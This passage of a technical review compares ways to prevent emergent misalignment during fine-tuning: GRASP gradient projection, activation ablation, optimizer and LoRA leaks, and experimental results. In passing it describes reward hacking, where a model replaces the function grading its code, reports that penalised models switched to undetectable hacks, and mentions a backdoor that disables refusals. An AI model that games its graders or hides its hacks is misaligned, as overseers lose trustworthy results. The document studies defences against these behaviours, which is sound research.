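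*GradShield* (2026) uses the same inner product to screen training data. An example counts as harmful if the update it causes points against the gradient of a safety score. To save computation, the method takes the safety gradient from a single prompt, using the model from before fine-tuning. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) gives some support for using so little data. It reports that the gradients of different refusal examples lie in nearly the same low-dimensional subspace, and that the gradient of one general refusal almost spans it. However, refusals tend to be worded similarly, and a behavior as varied as emergent misalignment may need many more examples.

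The main requirement is a differentiable score. The fraction of answers that a judge calls misaligned has no useful gradient, so Nadaf used a difference of log-probabilities:

M = log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)

Here q is a question unrelated to the training data, a⁺ is a misaligned answer and a⁻ is an aligned answer of similar length. The gradient of M is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a⁻ minus its gradient on a⁺, which is the same as subtracting the gradients of a contrasting pair. The subtraction cancels whatever the two examples have in common, so it works best when they differ only in the behavior.

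Nadaf measured the cosine between the gradient of M and the first update that fine-tuning on various datasets would make. A positive cosine means the update makes misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones.

| Weight change | Average cosine with the gradient of M |
|---|---|
| First update on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First update on the same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
| First update on secure code | 0.0184 |
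| First update on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First update on insecure code matched to the wrong prompts | 0.0317 |
| Entire weight change of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

By this measure, harmless chat moved the model further toward misaligned answers than insecure code did. Projecting out the gradient of M would therefore block a change that fine-tuning on almost any text causes. It might also miss most of what makes a model misaligned, since the three finished models had moved almost perpendicular to it. Those models were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, so the comparison with code is imperfect. A gradient taken at the starting weights describes only the beginning of training.

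The fairest comparison is between insecure code and the identical code with an educational framing. The insecure version had a larger effect on 69% of the question groups, but the average difference was about 7% of the effect that both versions shared. Subtracting one training gradient from the other would isolate the effect of malicious intent better than using either gradient alone, but the difference is small and therefore hard to estimate.

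### GRASP: reading the direction from an ordinary fine-tune

GRASP, a method from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, doesn't need labels or a measure of the behavior. The developer fine-tunes normally, extracts the leading component of the change in each weight matrix, discards the fine-tuned model, and trains again, projecting that component out of the gradient.

The extraction uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the weight change as a sum of rank-one matrices:

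ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The output directions u_i are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the input directions v_i, and the singular values σ_i are ordered from largest to smallest. The largest, σ₁, is the maximum value of uᵀΔWv over all unit vectors u and v.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat ΔW as proportional to the sum of the gradients g_i from N training examples. They assume that each gradient splits into an unwanted part and a task part, g_i = S_i + T_i, and make three further assumptions.

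They first assume that the unwanted factor is coherent, meaning that it pushes every example's gradient in the same direction and varies only in strength:

S_i = α_i u_S v_Sᵀ, with α_i > 0 and average strength ᾱ

A malicious persona would satisfy this if the model always detected it through one input direction v_S and expressed it through one output direction u_S.

They also assume that the task is complex:

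T_i = μ + ξ_i, with ‖μ‖_op ≤ ‖μ‖_F/√r

Here μ is the average task gradient and ξ_i is the variation between examples. The ξ_i are independent, with mean zero and expected squared size at most τ². ‖μ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of μ, and ‖μ‖_op is its largest singular value. The inequality holds when μ is spread about evenly over r directions. Insecure code, for instance, includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords, each of which might have its own direction.

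Finally, they assume that the unwanted factor dominates:

ᾱ ≫ ‖μ‖_F and ᾱ ≫ τ/√N

They argue that the pretrained model already has some skill at the task but assigns a low probability to the unwanted factor accompanying it. For example, a coding model assigns a low probability to a malicious actor having written every program it completes. Training on examples that combine the task with the unwanted factor should therefore produce large gradients, especially if earlier safety training suppressed the malicious persona.

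Under these assumptions, the identification theorem says that

|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖_F/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

Neither factor on the left can exceed 1, so when the right side is close to 1, the leading singular vectors nearly match the true directions. More data shrinks the last term but not the middle one. If the average task gradient is half as large as the unwanted one and covers 25 directions, the bound for a large dataset is 1 − 2(0.5)/5 = 0.8. If the task gradient covers only one direction, the bound is zero, which is uninformative.

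The proof compares two estimates of σ₁. Up to a constant, the weight change is

ΔW = Nᾱu_Sv_Sᵀ + Nμ + Σξ_i

σ₁ is the maximum of uᵀΔWv over all directions, so it is at least the value at the true directions u_S and v_S. There, the unwanted part contributes Nᾱ, the task subtracts at most N‖μ‖_F/√r, and the noise subtracts at most a term of order √N·τ. This gives a lower bound on σ₁. At the actual singular vectors u₁ and v₁, where uᵀΔWv equals σ₁, the unwanted part contributes Nᾱ(u₁·u_S)(v₁·v_S), and the task and noise add at most the same amounts. This gives an upper bound, which must be at least as large as the lower bound. Dividing that inequality by Nᾱ gives the theorem, with a factor of 2 because the task term appears in both bounds.

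### Choosing how many directions to remove

Representing an unwanted factor may require more than one direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to k directions by replacing ᾱ with the strength of the weakest one. If ε is the combined size of the task and noise terms relative to that strength, the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces is at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below one half, there is also a gap between the kth singular value and the next.

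This suggests choosing the k that maximizes log(σ_k/σ_{k+1}) among small values of k. They recommend checking that the gap appears at the same k across many weight matrices, random splits of the data or nearby checkpoints. If there is no stable gap, the theorem should not be applied.

Researchers measured the singular values at 196 weight matrices in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the first singular value accounted for 60.2% of the variance on average and was 2.3 times the second. After fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, the figures were 63.4% and 2.8. Each later singular value was only 1.1 to 1.4 times the next, so they removed one direction per matrix.

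These gaps are too small for a strong guarantee. The theorem implies that σ₁/σ₂ is at least (1 − ε)/ε, so a ratio of 2.3 requires ε to be at least 0.30. The upper bound on the sine of the angle is then at least 1/2.3, which corresponds to about 26 degrees. Only the best site in the medical model, with a ratio of 7, could have a bound as low as 8 degrees. The true error may be much smaller than these worst-case bounds, but a typical matrix does not satisfy the assumption that ε is close to zero.

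A gap can also arise without any unwanted behavior. The gradient sums δxᵀ over many words, which always includes a rank-one term, the average error signal times the average input. If the inputs have a large common component, this term can dominate the sum on any dataset.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers some independent support for using one direction. It found that the vectors LoRA adapters added to the model almost always lay along a single line, based on 20 words or word fragments from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. This makes a rank of one plausible but does not show what the line represents.

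### When the task dominates the update

GRASP removes the largest component of the gradient, whether it comes from the unwanted factor or the task. Suppose the unwanted factor has size 4 and the task consists of two other orthogonal directions, each of size 3. The task is larger in total, at √18 ≈ 4.2, but the top singular vectors still identify the unwanted factor. If the task instead has a single direction of size 10, the singular values are 10 and 4, a ratio of 2.5, which is similar to the ratios in the Qwen model. GRASP would then project out the task, and the unwanted factor could still grow.

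Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it a strength that the theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail. But the algorithm still returns a top singular vector when they fail. The researchers suggest that developers inspect this vector and judge whether it represents something worth removing. One way to judge is to delete the component from the first fine-tuned model and measure both task performance and the suspected behavior. Developers must know what behavior to look for to run this test, so the method needs more supervision in practice than in theory.

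Evidence from other models suggests that the largest component is often the intended one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used singular vectors of weight changes to find what fine-tuning had taught a model in *Watch the Weights*. In commercial chat models, these vectors revealed ordinary training priorities such as mathematical problem solving and the use of emoji. They also studied a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that turns off its refusals. A direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from others ranked only twelfth in its matrix, so they monitored 20 directions per matrix. A backdoor is a hard case for GRASP because the trigger appears in only some of the training examples, which violates the coherence assumption.

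Similarly, *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that adapters' weight changes differed mainly by training objective. Deng and colleagues even treat dominant update directions as trustworthy. In their mathematics experiments, an honest training run kept roughly the same dominant direction from step 20 to step 80, while a run in which the model learned to exploit the flaw drifted away from it.

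Nadaf tested the leading directions of misaligned models more directly. He built a shared subspace of eight output directions from the weight changes of the three models trained on bad advice. A new fine-tune on bad data placed 17.1% of its update in this subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Yet blocking the subspace during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Blocking it also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a competent villain on request, while blocking eight random directions did not. The leading directions were clearly connected to the persona, but training could produce most of the misalignment without them.

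The best evidence for GRASP's assumption comes from the insecure-code experiment. Blocking the top direction eliminated misalignment, while the model still wrote vulnerable code on 92.3% of test prompts, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that task performance would have collapsed if the top direction had encoded the task. The loss of misalignment is good evidence that the direction mattered to the persona. The task score is weaker evidence that the direction didn't encode the task, because GRASP blocks only one dimension per matrix and the model could have learned the task through others. The model also needed a third pass through the data to reach 92.3%.

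### Testing hacking vectors as classifiers

Labels for reward hacking are especially valuable but also especially hard to get. A detector can label only the hacks it catches, and Ward and colleagues found that penalizing those hacks led models to adopt undetectable ones. A direction computed from a few artificial examples would help if it could be used to recognize new hacks.

In an experiment from July 2026, a researcher trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that graded its answers. The researcher wrote about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions and averaged the differences between them to get a hacking vector. They then used this vector to choose which training updates to divert into a disposable part of the model, a technique known as gradient routing.

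Without routing, the model cheated on 32.3% of held-out problems. Routing with the hacking vector reduced this to zero, but so did routing with a placebo vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves. A random direction reduced it to 9.4%.

This happened because the experimenter, to save time, had inserted four cheating solutions from another model into each batch of about 32 during the first 30 training steps. The honest solutions all came from the model in training. A direction could therefore separate the two groups by detecting which model wrote a solution, without representing cheating, and almost any meaningful direction could do this.

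The experimenter then collected honest and cheating solutions that the model had produced by itself, and scored how well several directions classified held-out examples. The score, F₀.₅, combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that cheat) with recall (the share of cheating solutions that are flagged), giving more weight to precision. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Examples used to find the direction | In the residual stream | In the weight gradients | Inside the LoRA adapter | At the LoRA adapter's output |
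|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Vampires and werewolves (placebo) | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Solutions with true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No direction built from artificial pairs reached 0.5. In the weight gradients, the placebo did better than the hand-written pairs and nearly as well as the model-written pairs, and even the direction fitted to true labels reached only 0.57. At the adapter's output, the direction fitted to true labels did worse than the one built from model-written pairs, which suggests that some of these differences are noise.

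Changes in the model's representations during training probably don't explain the failure. In a similar programming environment, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted directions for three concepts, including taking shortcuts, before and after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between each concept's two directions was at least 0.99, whether or not the model had learned to cheat. A direction can evidently stay stable during training and still be too imprecise to sort individual solutions.

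Gradient projection doesn't need to classify each example, so a direction with a poor score might still capture the average effect of cheating on the weights. The placebo result still matters for gradient projection, because a random direction is a weak baseline. It has almost no overlap with anything the model represents, so beating it shows only that the chosen direction corresponds to something the model represents. Comparing the chosen direction with one from an unrelated pair of topics would test whether what it represents is related to the behavior.

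## Applying the projection and what it guarantees

Once a developer has chosen a direction to block in each weight matrix, GRASP replaces the ordinary training step with the closest step that leaves a chosen statistic unchanged. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues derive this rule by treating the choice of step as an optimization problem.

### The closest permitted step

For a weight matrix W and a blocked direction D = uvᵀ, the statistic is

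h(W) = ⟨W, D⟩ = uᵀWv

This number measures how strongly the matrix turns the input direction v into the output direction u. Each matrix has its own statistic. Let J be the table of their derivatives, with a row for each statistic and a column for each weight in the model. A small step s changes the statistics by about Js, so leaving them unchanged to first order means Js = 0. If d is the ordinary step, the problem is to

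minimize ½‖s − d‖² subject to Js = 0

Adding a multiplier λ for each constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives s = d − Jᵀλ. Substituting this into Js = 0 gives JJᵀλ = Jd, and therefore

s = d − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jd

In GRASP, each row of J contains the entries of one matrix's D and zeros everywhere else. The rows don't overlap and each has length 1, so JJᵀ is the identity. The formula then splits into a separate rule for each matrix, which is the gradient projection from the start:

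g′ = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

The inverse matters when the directions blocked in the same matrix aren't orthogonal to each other. With two weights and the blocked directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), only the zero step is orthogonal to both, but subtracting the components of d = (1, 2) along each direction separately leaves (−1.32, 0.24). GRASP avoids this problem because singular vectors are orthogonal.

The projected step still reduces the training loss. Since g′ is orthogonal to what the projection removed, ⟨g, g′⟩ = ‖g′‖², and a small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g′‖². *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same identity. Its method, GOAL, trains a model to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous and projects the gradients of those examples away from the main directions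 of refusal training.

### GRASP's three stages and their cost

GRASP first runs the ordinary fine-tune, then takes u and v from the last checkpoint and freezes them. It then resets the adapter to zero and trains again, projecting every gradient before the optimizer uses it. In the insecure-code experiment on the 32-billion-parameter model, this blocked one direction in each of 448 matrices.

The subtraction takes little computation. By the outer-product formula, uᵀgv is the sum of (u·δ)(x·v) over the words or word fragments in the batch, so the computer doesn't have to build the full gradient matrix. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the two inner products take about 10,000 multiplications per word or word fragment, while multiplying the input by the matrix once takes 26 million.

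Because the procedure trains the model twice, it takes much more training than ordinary fine-tuning. In the insecure-code experiment, the ordinary run made about two passes through the data and the projected run made up to three, so the whole procedure took up to about two and a half times as much training.

### How much of each component the projection removes

The selective-ablation theorem uses the same assumptions as the identification theorem: a coherent unwanted factor with average strength ᾱ, an average task gradient μ spread evenly over r directions, and an unwanted factor that dominates. Under these assumptions, the projection removes a fraction

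1 − O(‖μ‖_F/(ᾱ√r)) − O(1/√N)

of the unwanted component of any later gradient, and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task component.

The bound for the task follows from the definition of the largest singular value. The inner product of μ with any direction uvᵀ is at most ‖μ‖_op, which is at most ‖μ‖_F/√r. For example, if the task has 25 orthogonal directions of size 1, its total size is √25 = 5, and the projection removes at most 1, or a fifth. If the task has only one direction, the projection could remove all of it.

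Gradients from individual examples also vary around the average task gradient. The proof makes the extra assumption that this variation is equally likely to point in any direction. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, the projection then removes only about 1/5,120 of the variation, but it would remove much more if the variation were concentrated along the blocked direction.

The bound on what remains of the unwanted component is weaker than the proof states. Let c = (u·u_S)(v·v_S) be the overlap between the blocked direction and the true one, which the identification theorem bounds from below. The projection subtracts a piece whose length is c times that of the unwanted component. The proof gives the remainder as about 1 − c of the original length, but the remainder is at right angles to the subtracted piece, so the correct fraction is √(1 − c²). With an overlap of 0.8, 60% of the length remains,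 rather than the 20% given by the proof's formula.

Part of that remainder still points along the true direction. Its share is 1 − c², where c is the overlap, so the unwanted component keeps growing at 36% of its previous rate with an overlap of 0.8 and at about 4% with an overlap of 0.98. The theorem's qualitative conclusion still holds as the overlap approaches 1, but a moderately accurate direction only slows the growth, and the component can still become as large in a longer training run.

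The theorem also assumes that the unwanted factor keeps the same direction throughout the second run. But blocking one direction changes the model, and later gradients may strengthen the behavior along another. Even if the direction stays fixed, the curvature of the loss can bring the behavior back over long training.

### Adam rescales the projected gradient

All of this assumes plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, only the sign of each weight's gradient matters.

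Suppose that g = (5, 0) and the blocked direction is D = (0.6, 0.8). The component along D is 3, so the projected gradient is

g′ = (5, 0) − 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

The projected gradient is orthogonal to D = (0.6, 0.8). Adam turns it into (1, −1), whose component along D is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Without the projection, Adam would have used (1, 0), with a component of 0.6. The projection shrinks and reverses the movement along D but doesn't eliminate it. More generally, *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) shows that once an optimizer rescales a gradient, the step's effect on another objective can even have the opposite sign from what the raw gradients imply.

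Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the leak in their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice with AdamW. For each of the 196 matrices, they divided the weight change along the blocked direction by the size of the whole weight change.

| Training | Mean alignment | Median alignment | Largest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.976 |
| GRASP | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.061 |

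The mean fell by a factor of about 49, and every matrix improved by a factor of at least 18. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to running averages that Adam accumulated before the projection began. That can't be the whole explanation, because the numerical example leaks on the first step, when those averages are empty.

Chen and colleagues found similarly small leaks with a different measure. After AdamW rescaled a projected gradient, between 3.6% and 4.7% of its length lay in the blocked subspace, depending on the model. This was 84% to 89% less than without the projection. They turned off weight decay, the part of AdamW that steadily shrinks the weights. In full fine-tuning, weight decay would shrink the pretrained weights' component along the blocked direction, which gradient projection is supposed to preserve.

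Adam causes more trouble when a method removes only part of a component. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn several tasks in sequence and use projection to avoid forgetting earlier ones. Halving the gradient along a protected direction also halves the number by which Adam divides it. For a single weight, these effects cancel exactly, so the protection does nothing. In the paper's experiment, halving the gradient raised the effective learning rate along the protected directions by a factor of 2.14, close to the predicted 2.

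The repair uses the projected gradient for Adam's running average but the original gradient for the average of squares. On a sequence of eight kinds of text, a small model's forgetting score was 12.6 without any protection, 11.0 with the ordinary method, and 9.1 with the repair. Instead adjusting the ordinary method's denominator to match the effective learning rates lowered its score to 9.4, which is good evidence that the denominator caused most of the difference.

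When successive tasks had strongly overlapping gradients, however, the repair alone produced more forgetting than no protection (a score of 14.1 against 13.2). Hu and colleagues reduced the score to 9.4 by automatically weakening the projection as the overlap increased. The full method added less than 2% to the running time.

GRASP removes the whole component, so it avoids the problem of Adam canceling a partial reduction. But the repair wouldn't make GRASP exact either, because Adam would still divide different weights by different numbers, which is enough to tilt the gradient back toward the blocked direction.

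### Projecting the finished update

An alternative is to let Adam compute its step and then project that step, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) do with Adam-NSCL in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*. When training changes the weight matrix directly, the projected step has no component along the blocked direction. This also stops old momentum from moving the weights in that direction, which matters if the projection begins partway through a run. Projecting only new gradients would let the blocked component already stored in Adam's running average keep moving the weights, although with the usual settings that component halves about every seven steps.

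However, the projected step may no longer reduce the loss. Wang, Li and colleagues proved that it never points against Adam's original step, but it can still point in a direction that increases the loss. The table shows Adam's first step under different rules when g = (4, 1) and D = (0.8, 0.6). Training multiplies the direction shown by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

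| Rule | Direction | Component along D | Loss change per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam without projection | (1, 1) | 1.4 | −5 |
| Project the gradient, then apply Adam | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −3 |
| Apply Adam, then project | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0 | +0.32 |
| Project using Adam's scaling | (0.46, −0.62) | 0 | −1.23 |

The last rule comes from solving the original problem again with a different measure of distance. Let S be the diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors, here 1/4 and 1, so that Adam's direction is Sg. If a change to a weight counts for less when Adam's scaling factor for that weight is large, the closest permitted step is

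s = Sg − (⟨D, Sg⟩/⟨D, SD⟩) · SD

This step satisfies the constraint exactly and, to first order, never increases the loss when there is no momentum. It needs only one extra rescaling of D at each step. For full fine-tuning it is better in principle than either of the simpler orders, but the leaks in GRASP and GOAL are small, so the practical benefit may be modest.

### LoRA trains two factors

With LoRA, even plain gradient descent can leak. GRASP's rule applies to the gradient g of a whole weight matrix, but LoRA trains only the factors of an addition BA. *AltLoRA* (2025) gives the gradients of the factors, which are gAᵀ for B and Bᵀg for A, apart from a constant. If the projected gradient g′ replaces g, one step changes the factors to

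B − ηg′Aᵀ and A − ηBᵀg′

Multiplying these and subtracting the old product gives the change in BA:

−η(g′AᵀA + BBᵀg′) + η²g′AᵀBᵀg′

*LoRA-GA²* (2026) derives the same expression for an ordinary gradient. To first order, the change along the blocked direction is therefore

−η(uᵀg′AᵀAv + uᵀBBᵀg′v)

The projection guarantees only that uᵀg′v = 0. In the first term, AᵀA can turn v into a different input direction, and in the second, BBᵀ can turn u into a different output direction, so either term can be nonzero.

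For example, let u = v = (1, 0), so the blocked component is the top left entry of a 2 by 2 matrix. Suppose the only nonzero entry of g′ is a 1 at the top right. If A = (1, 1) and B = 0, the step subtracts η from both entries in the top row, including the blocked one. This adapter receives only the sum of the two inputs, so it can't change the response to the second input without changing the response to the first.

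The leak vanishes if AᵀAv is a multiple of v and BBᵀu is a multiple of u. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and with B = 0, which removes the second term. If the entries of A are independent with mean zero and variance 1/m, where m is the adapter's rank, AᵀA equals the identity on average, so the leak averages zero over random draws of A. But each training run uses only one draw, and *LoRA-GA²* shows that the resulting errors in the gradient are large when the rank is much smaller than the number of inputs.

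Most of that error goes in other directions. Leaving out the learning rate, for a random A the leak has a standard deviation of ‖uᵀg′‖/√m, and the whole change has a typical size of ‖g′‖√(1 + (d + 1)/m), where d is the matrix's number of inputs. The ratio of the leak to the whole change is therefore at most 1/√(d + m + 1). Most matrices in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model have 1,536 inputs, and GRASP used rank 16, which gives a bound of about 0.025.

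The measured mean of 0.015 is similar. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured the final product BA, so their figure includes the leaks from both AdamW and the LoRA factors. But the calculation applies only to the start of training. As B grows and A adapts to the data, the factors are no longer random and their errors may stop canceling. An adapter that starts with a nonzero B, as in *LoRA-GA²*, has both terms from the first step.

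A developer can eliminate the leak by building the constraint into the adapter. *OPLoRA* (2025) does this to protect the strongest directions of the pretrained weights, replacing BA with PBA, where P projects out the protected output directions. No optimizer can then produce a weight change that writes along them. This blocks an output direction for every input, which is much more than GRASP does. Blocking only uvᵀ would require the model to use

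W + BA − (uᵀBAv)uvᵀ

The chain rule then produces the same projected gradient g′ automatically. The product of the factors may still drift along uvᵀ, but the model never uses that component.

The adapter can also be corrected after training. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov et al., 2026) estimates a safety-related subspace from the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. It then finds the weight change closest to the trained one, with a penalty on the parts outside this subspace. The solution divides each part by 1 plus its penalty, which shrinks the penalized parts without deleting them.

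They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning it on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. Ordinary LoRA raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 2.69% to 60.58%, and the correction lowered it to 1.73%. Fine-tuning also raised the average score for following instructions from 73.57% to 82.96%, and the correction lowered it to 79.20%.

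Correcting the weights after training gives the rest of the model no chance to adjust. In the two-weight example, restoring the second weight to 0.5 afterward reduces the output on the training example from 2 to 1.25, whereas training with gradient projection still reaches 2. With LoRA, deleting a component can also increase the rank of the weight change. Compressing the change back to its original rank, as Marchenko Breneur and colleagues do, can then restore some of what the correction deleted.

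### A fixed weight can still produce a larger activation

Constraining the weights doesn't hold the activations constant, even if the constraint is perfectly enforced. Suppose a first layer turns an input of 1 into two features, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.2. A second layer adds 0.5h₂ along an unwanted direction u, so the activation along u starts at 0.1. Gradient projection holds the coefficient 0.5 fixed. In the first layer, it blocks changes to the weight that produces h₁ but leaves the weight that produces h₂ free to change.

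If training raises that free weight from 0.2 to 2, the unwanted activation along u rises from 0.1 to 1, even though both blocked weights keep their original values. The second layer could also raise it to 1 by itself, by learning to write 0.9h₁ along u, because the projection blocks only the link from h₂. Activation ablation would remove the effect of both changes, since it deletes the component along u whichever weights produced it.

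GRASP makes such detours less likely, but not impossible, by blocking a direction in every matrix that LoRA modifies. These directions are chosen from the largest changes in the ordinary run. A detour could help explain why gradient projection failed for Nadaf where ablation during training worked, although the poor match between activation and weight directions could also explain it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports signs of a similar detour with a method that restrains selected internal features during training. Misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough, apparently through other features or layers.

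Constraints on weights can guarantee fixed activations if they cover enough directions. Adam-NSCL requires each layer's update ΔW to satisfy ΔWx = 0 for every input x that the layer receives on a set of protected examples. The first layer's output on those examples then stays the same, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before. The same holds for each later layer, so the network's final output on those examples cannot change.

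This guarantee is much stricter than GRASP's single constraint per matrix. Real activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so no nonzero update satisfies the condition exactly. Adam-NSCL therefore allows updates along the input directions in which the protected examples vary least, which changes the output slightly. It also must store a d by d matrix for each layer with d inputs, whereas GRASP stores two vectors.

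To use this method against an unwanted behavior, a developer would need examples of ordinary prompts on which the model's behavior should stay the same. If those prompts produced activations similar to those from the fine-tuning data, the constraint would also prevent the model from learning the intended skill.

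## Experiments that compare the two interventions

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that projecting gradients worked better, while Nadaf found that ablating activations during training worked better. The experiments used different models and data. They also differed in where the directions came from, how the projection used them, and which matrices training changed.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

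Both papers compare their methods with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. CAFT projects chosen directions out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. To find these directions, a developer must first train a misaligned model and compare it with the original. One version, CAFT-PCA, uses principal components, the directions of greatest variation in that comparison. The other, CAFT-SAE, uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

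A person then inspects the candidate directions and picks the ones that look related to the unwanted behavior. Nadaf reports that skipping this step and ablating the leading principal components removed the misalignment but also destroyed the intended skill. Casademunt and colleagues found that including 100 harmless examples in the training data achieved the same result as CAFT, so CAFT is mainly useful when the developer can't change the data.

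### GRASP on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. A judge model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned. They report a raw misalignment rate and a filtered rate that leaves out incoherent answers. The skill score is the share of 1,000 test prompts on which the model wrote vulnerable code. The original model did so on 39.9% of them.

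| Training | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, raw | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT-PCA | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT-SAE | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labeled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labeled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
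| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Projecting the labeled direction, which is the mean-difference direction for misalignment, out of the gradient seemed to work after one pass through the data, but by the end of the second pass the filtered rate was almost back to that of ordinary training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had found new directions for the persona. The good result after one pass may also reflect how little the model had learned by then. Its skill score was only 78.8%, and the table has no ordinary run of the same length to compare it with. The raw rate stayed far below 59.1%, so the projection had some lasting effect.

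GRASP's misalignment stayed at zero while its skill score rose from 86.2% to 92.3%. This is good evidence that the weight change from ordinary fine-tuning is a better source of directions for gradient projection than labeled activations. It is much weaker evidence on whether to intervene on gradients or activations, because nobody ablated GRASP's directions from this model's activations. CAFT used different directions, and its figures apparently come from the original CAFT experiments. GRASP's advantage could therefore come from its directions, from the gradient projection, or from other differences in training.

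GRASP's lead in skill score came from the third pass. After two passes, its score was between those of the two CAFT versions. The difference in misalignment is also small. GRASP gave no misaligned answers in about 800, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.37%. CAFT-PCA's rate was 0.5%, which is four misaligned answers if it was also measured on about 800. The comparison didn't include a run that blocked random directions, so it doesn't show how much any similar constraint on training would have helped.

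### Medical and financial advice

In two smaller experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues included an activation baseline that used directions from the weight change. They took the leading output direction from the matrix that writes each attention layer's result into the residual stream, then projected these directions out of the activations, either throughout training or only when the model was in use.

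The first experiment used 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone, so the skill that training was meant to teach was itself harmful. A judge scored each of 150 answers to new medical questions from 0 to 5, based on how closely it followed the instructions used to create the data.

| Training | Misaligned, filtered | Misaligned, raw | Adherence on medical questions |
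|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.28 |
| Activation ablation during training | 1.3% | 1.1% | 2.85 |
| Activation ablation at use only | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 |

Ablation at use gave the lowest misalignment but damaged the model. The ablated model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and properly engaged with only 33% of the medical ones.

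GRASP left fewer misaligned answers than ablation during training, but ablation gave better adherence than both GRASP and ordinary fine-tuning. In a sample of 800, the filtered rates correspond to about 22 misaligned answers for ordinary training, 10 for ablation and 4 for GRASP. The drop from 22 to 4 is unlikely to be chance. But if ablation and GRASP had equal true rates, their 14 misaligned answers would split at least as unevenly as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. Even that figure assumes the answers are independent, although they come from only eight questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either remedy is better.

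The other experiment used finance posts from Reddit. GPT-4o classified the political slant of 16,358 documents, and the researchers built a training set from all 2,385 right-leaning posts and 1,022 neutral ones. They then measured whether the model's slant had shifted on topics such as immigration and gun control. A right-leaning continuation scored 1, a left-leaning one 0, and a neutral or mixed one 0.5. A separate score from 0 to 5 measured the substance of the model's financial advice, ignoring politics and tone.

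| Model | Right-leaning score | Change from original | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.336 | 0 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Activation ablation during training | 0.459 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Activation ablation at use only | 0.416 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP did best among the fine-tuned models on both measures. The difference also showed in individual answers. When prompted to continue a sentence about the proper role of government, the ordinary fine-tune produced text accusing legislators of trying to force socialism on Americans, while GRASP's continuation discussed property and security without the accusation.

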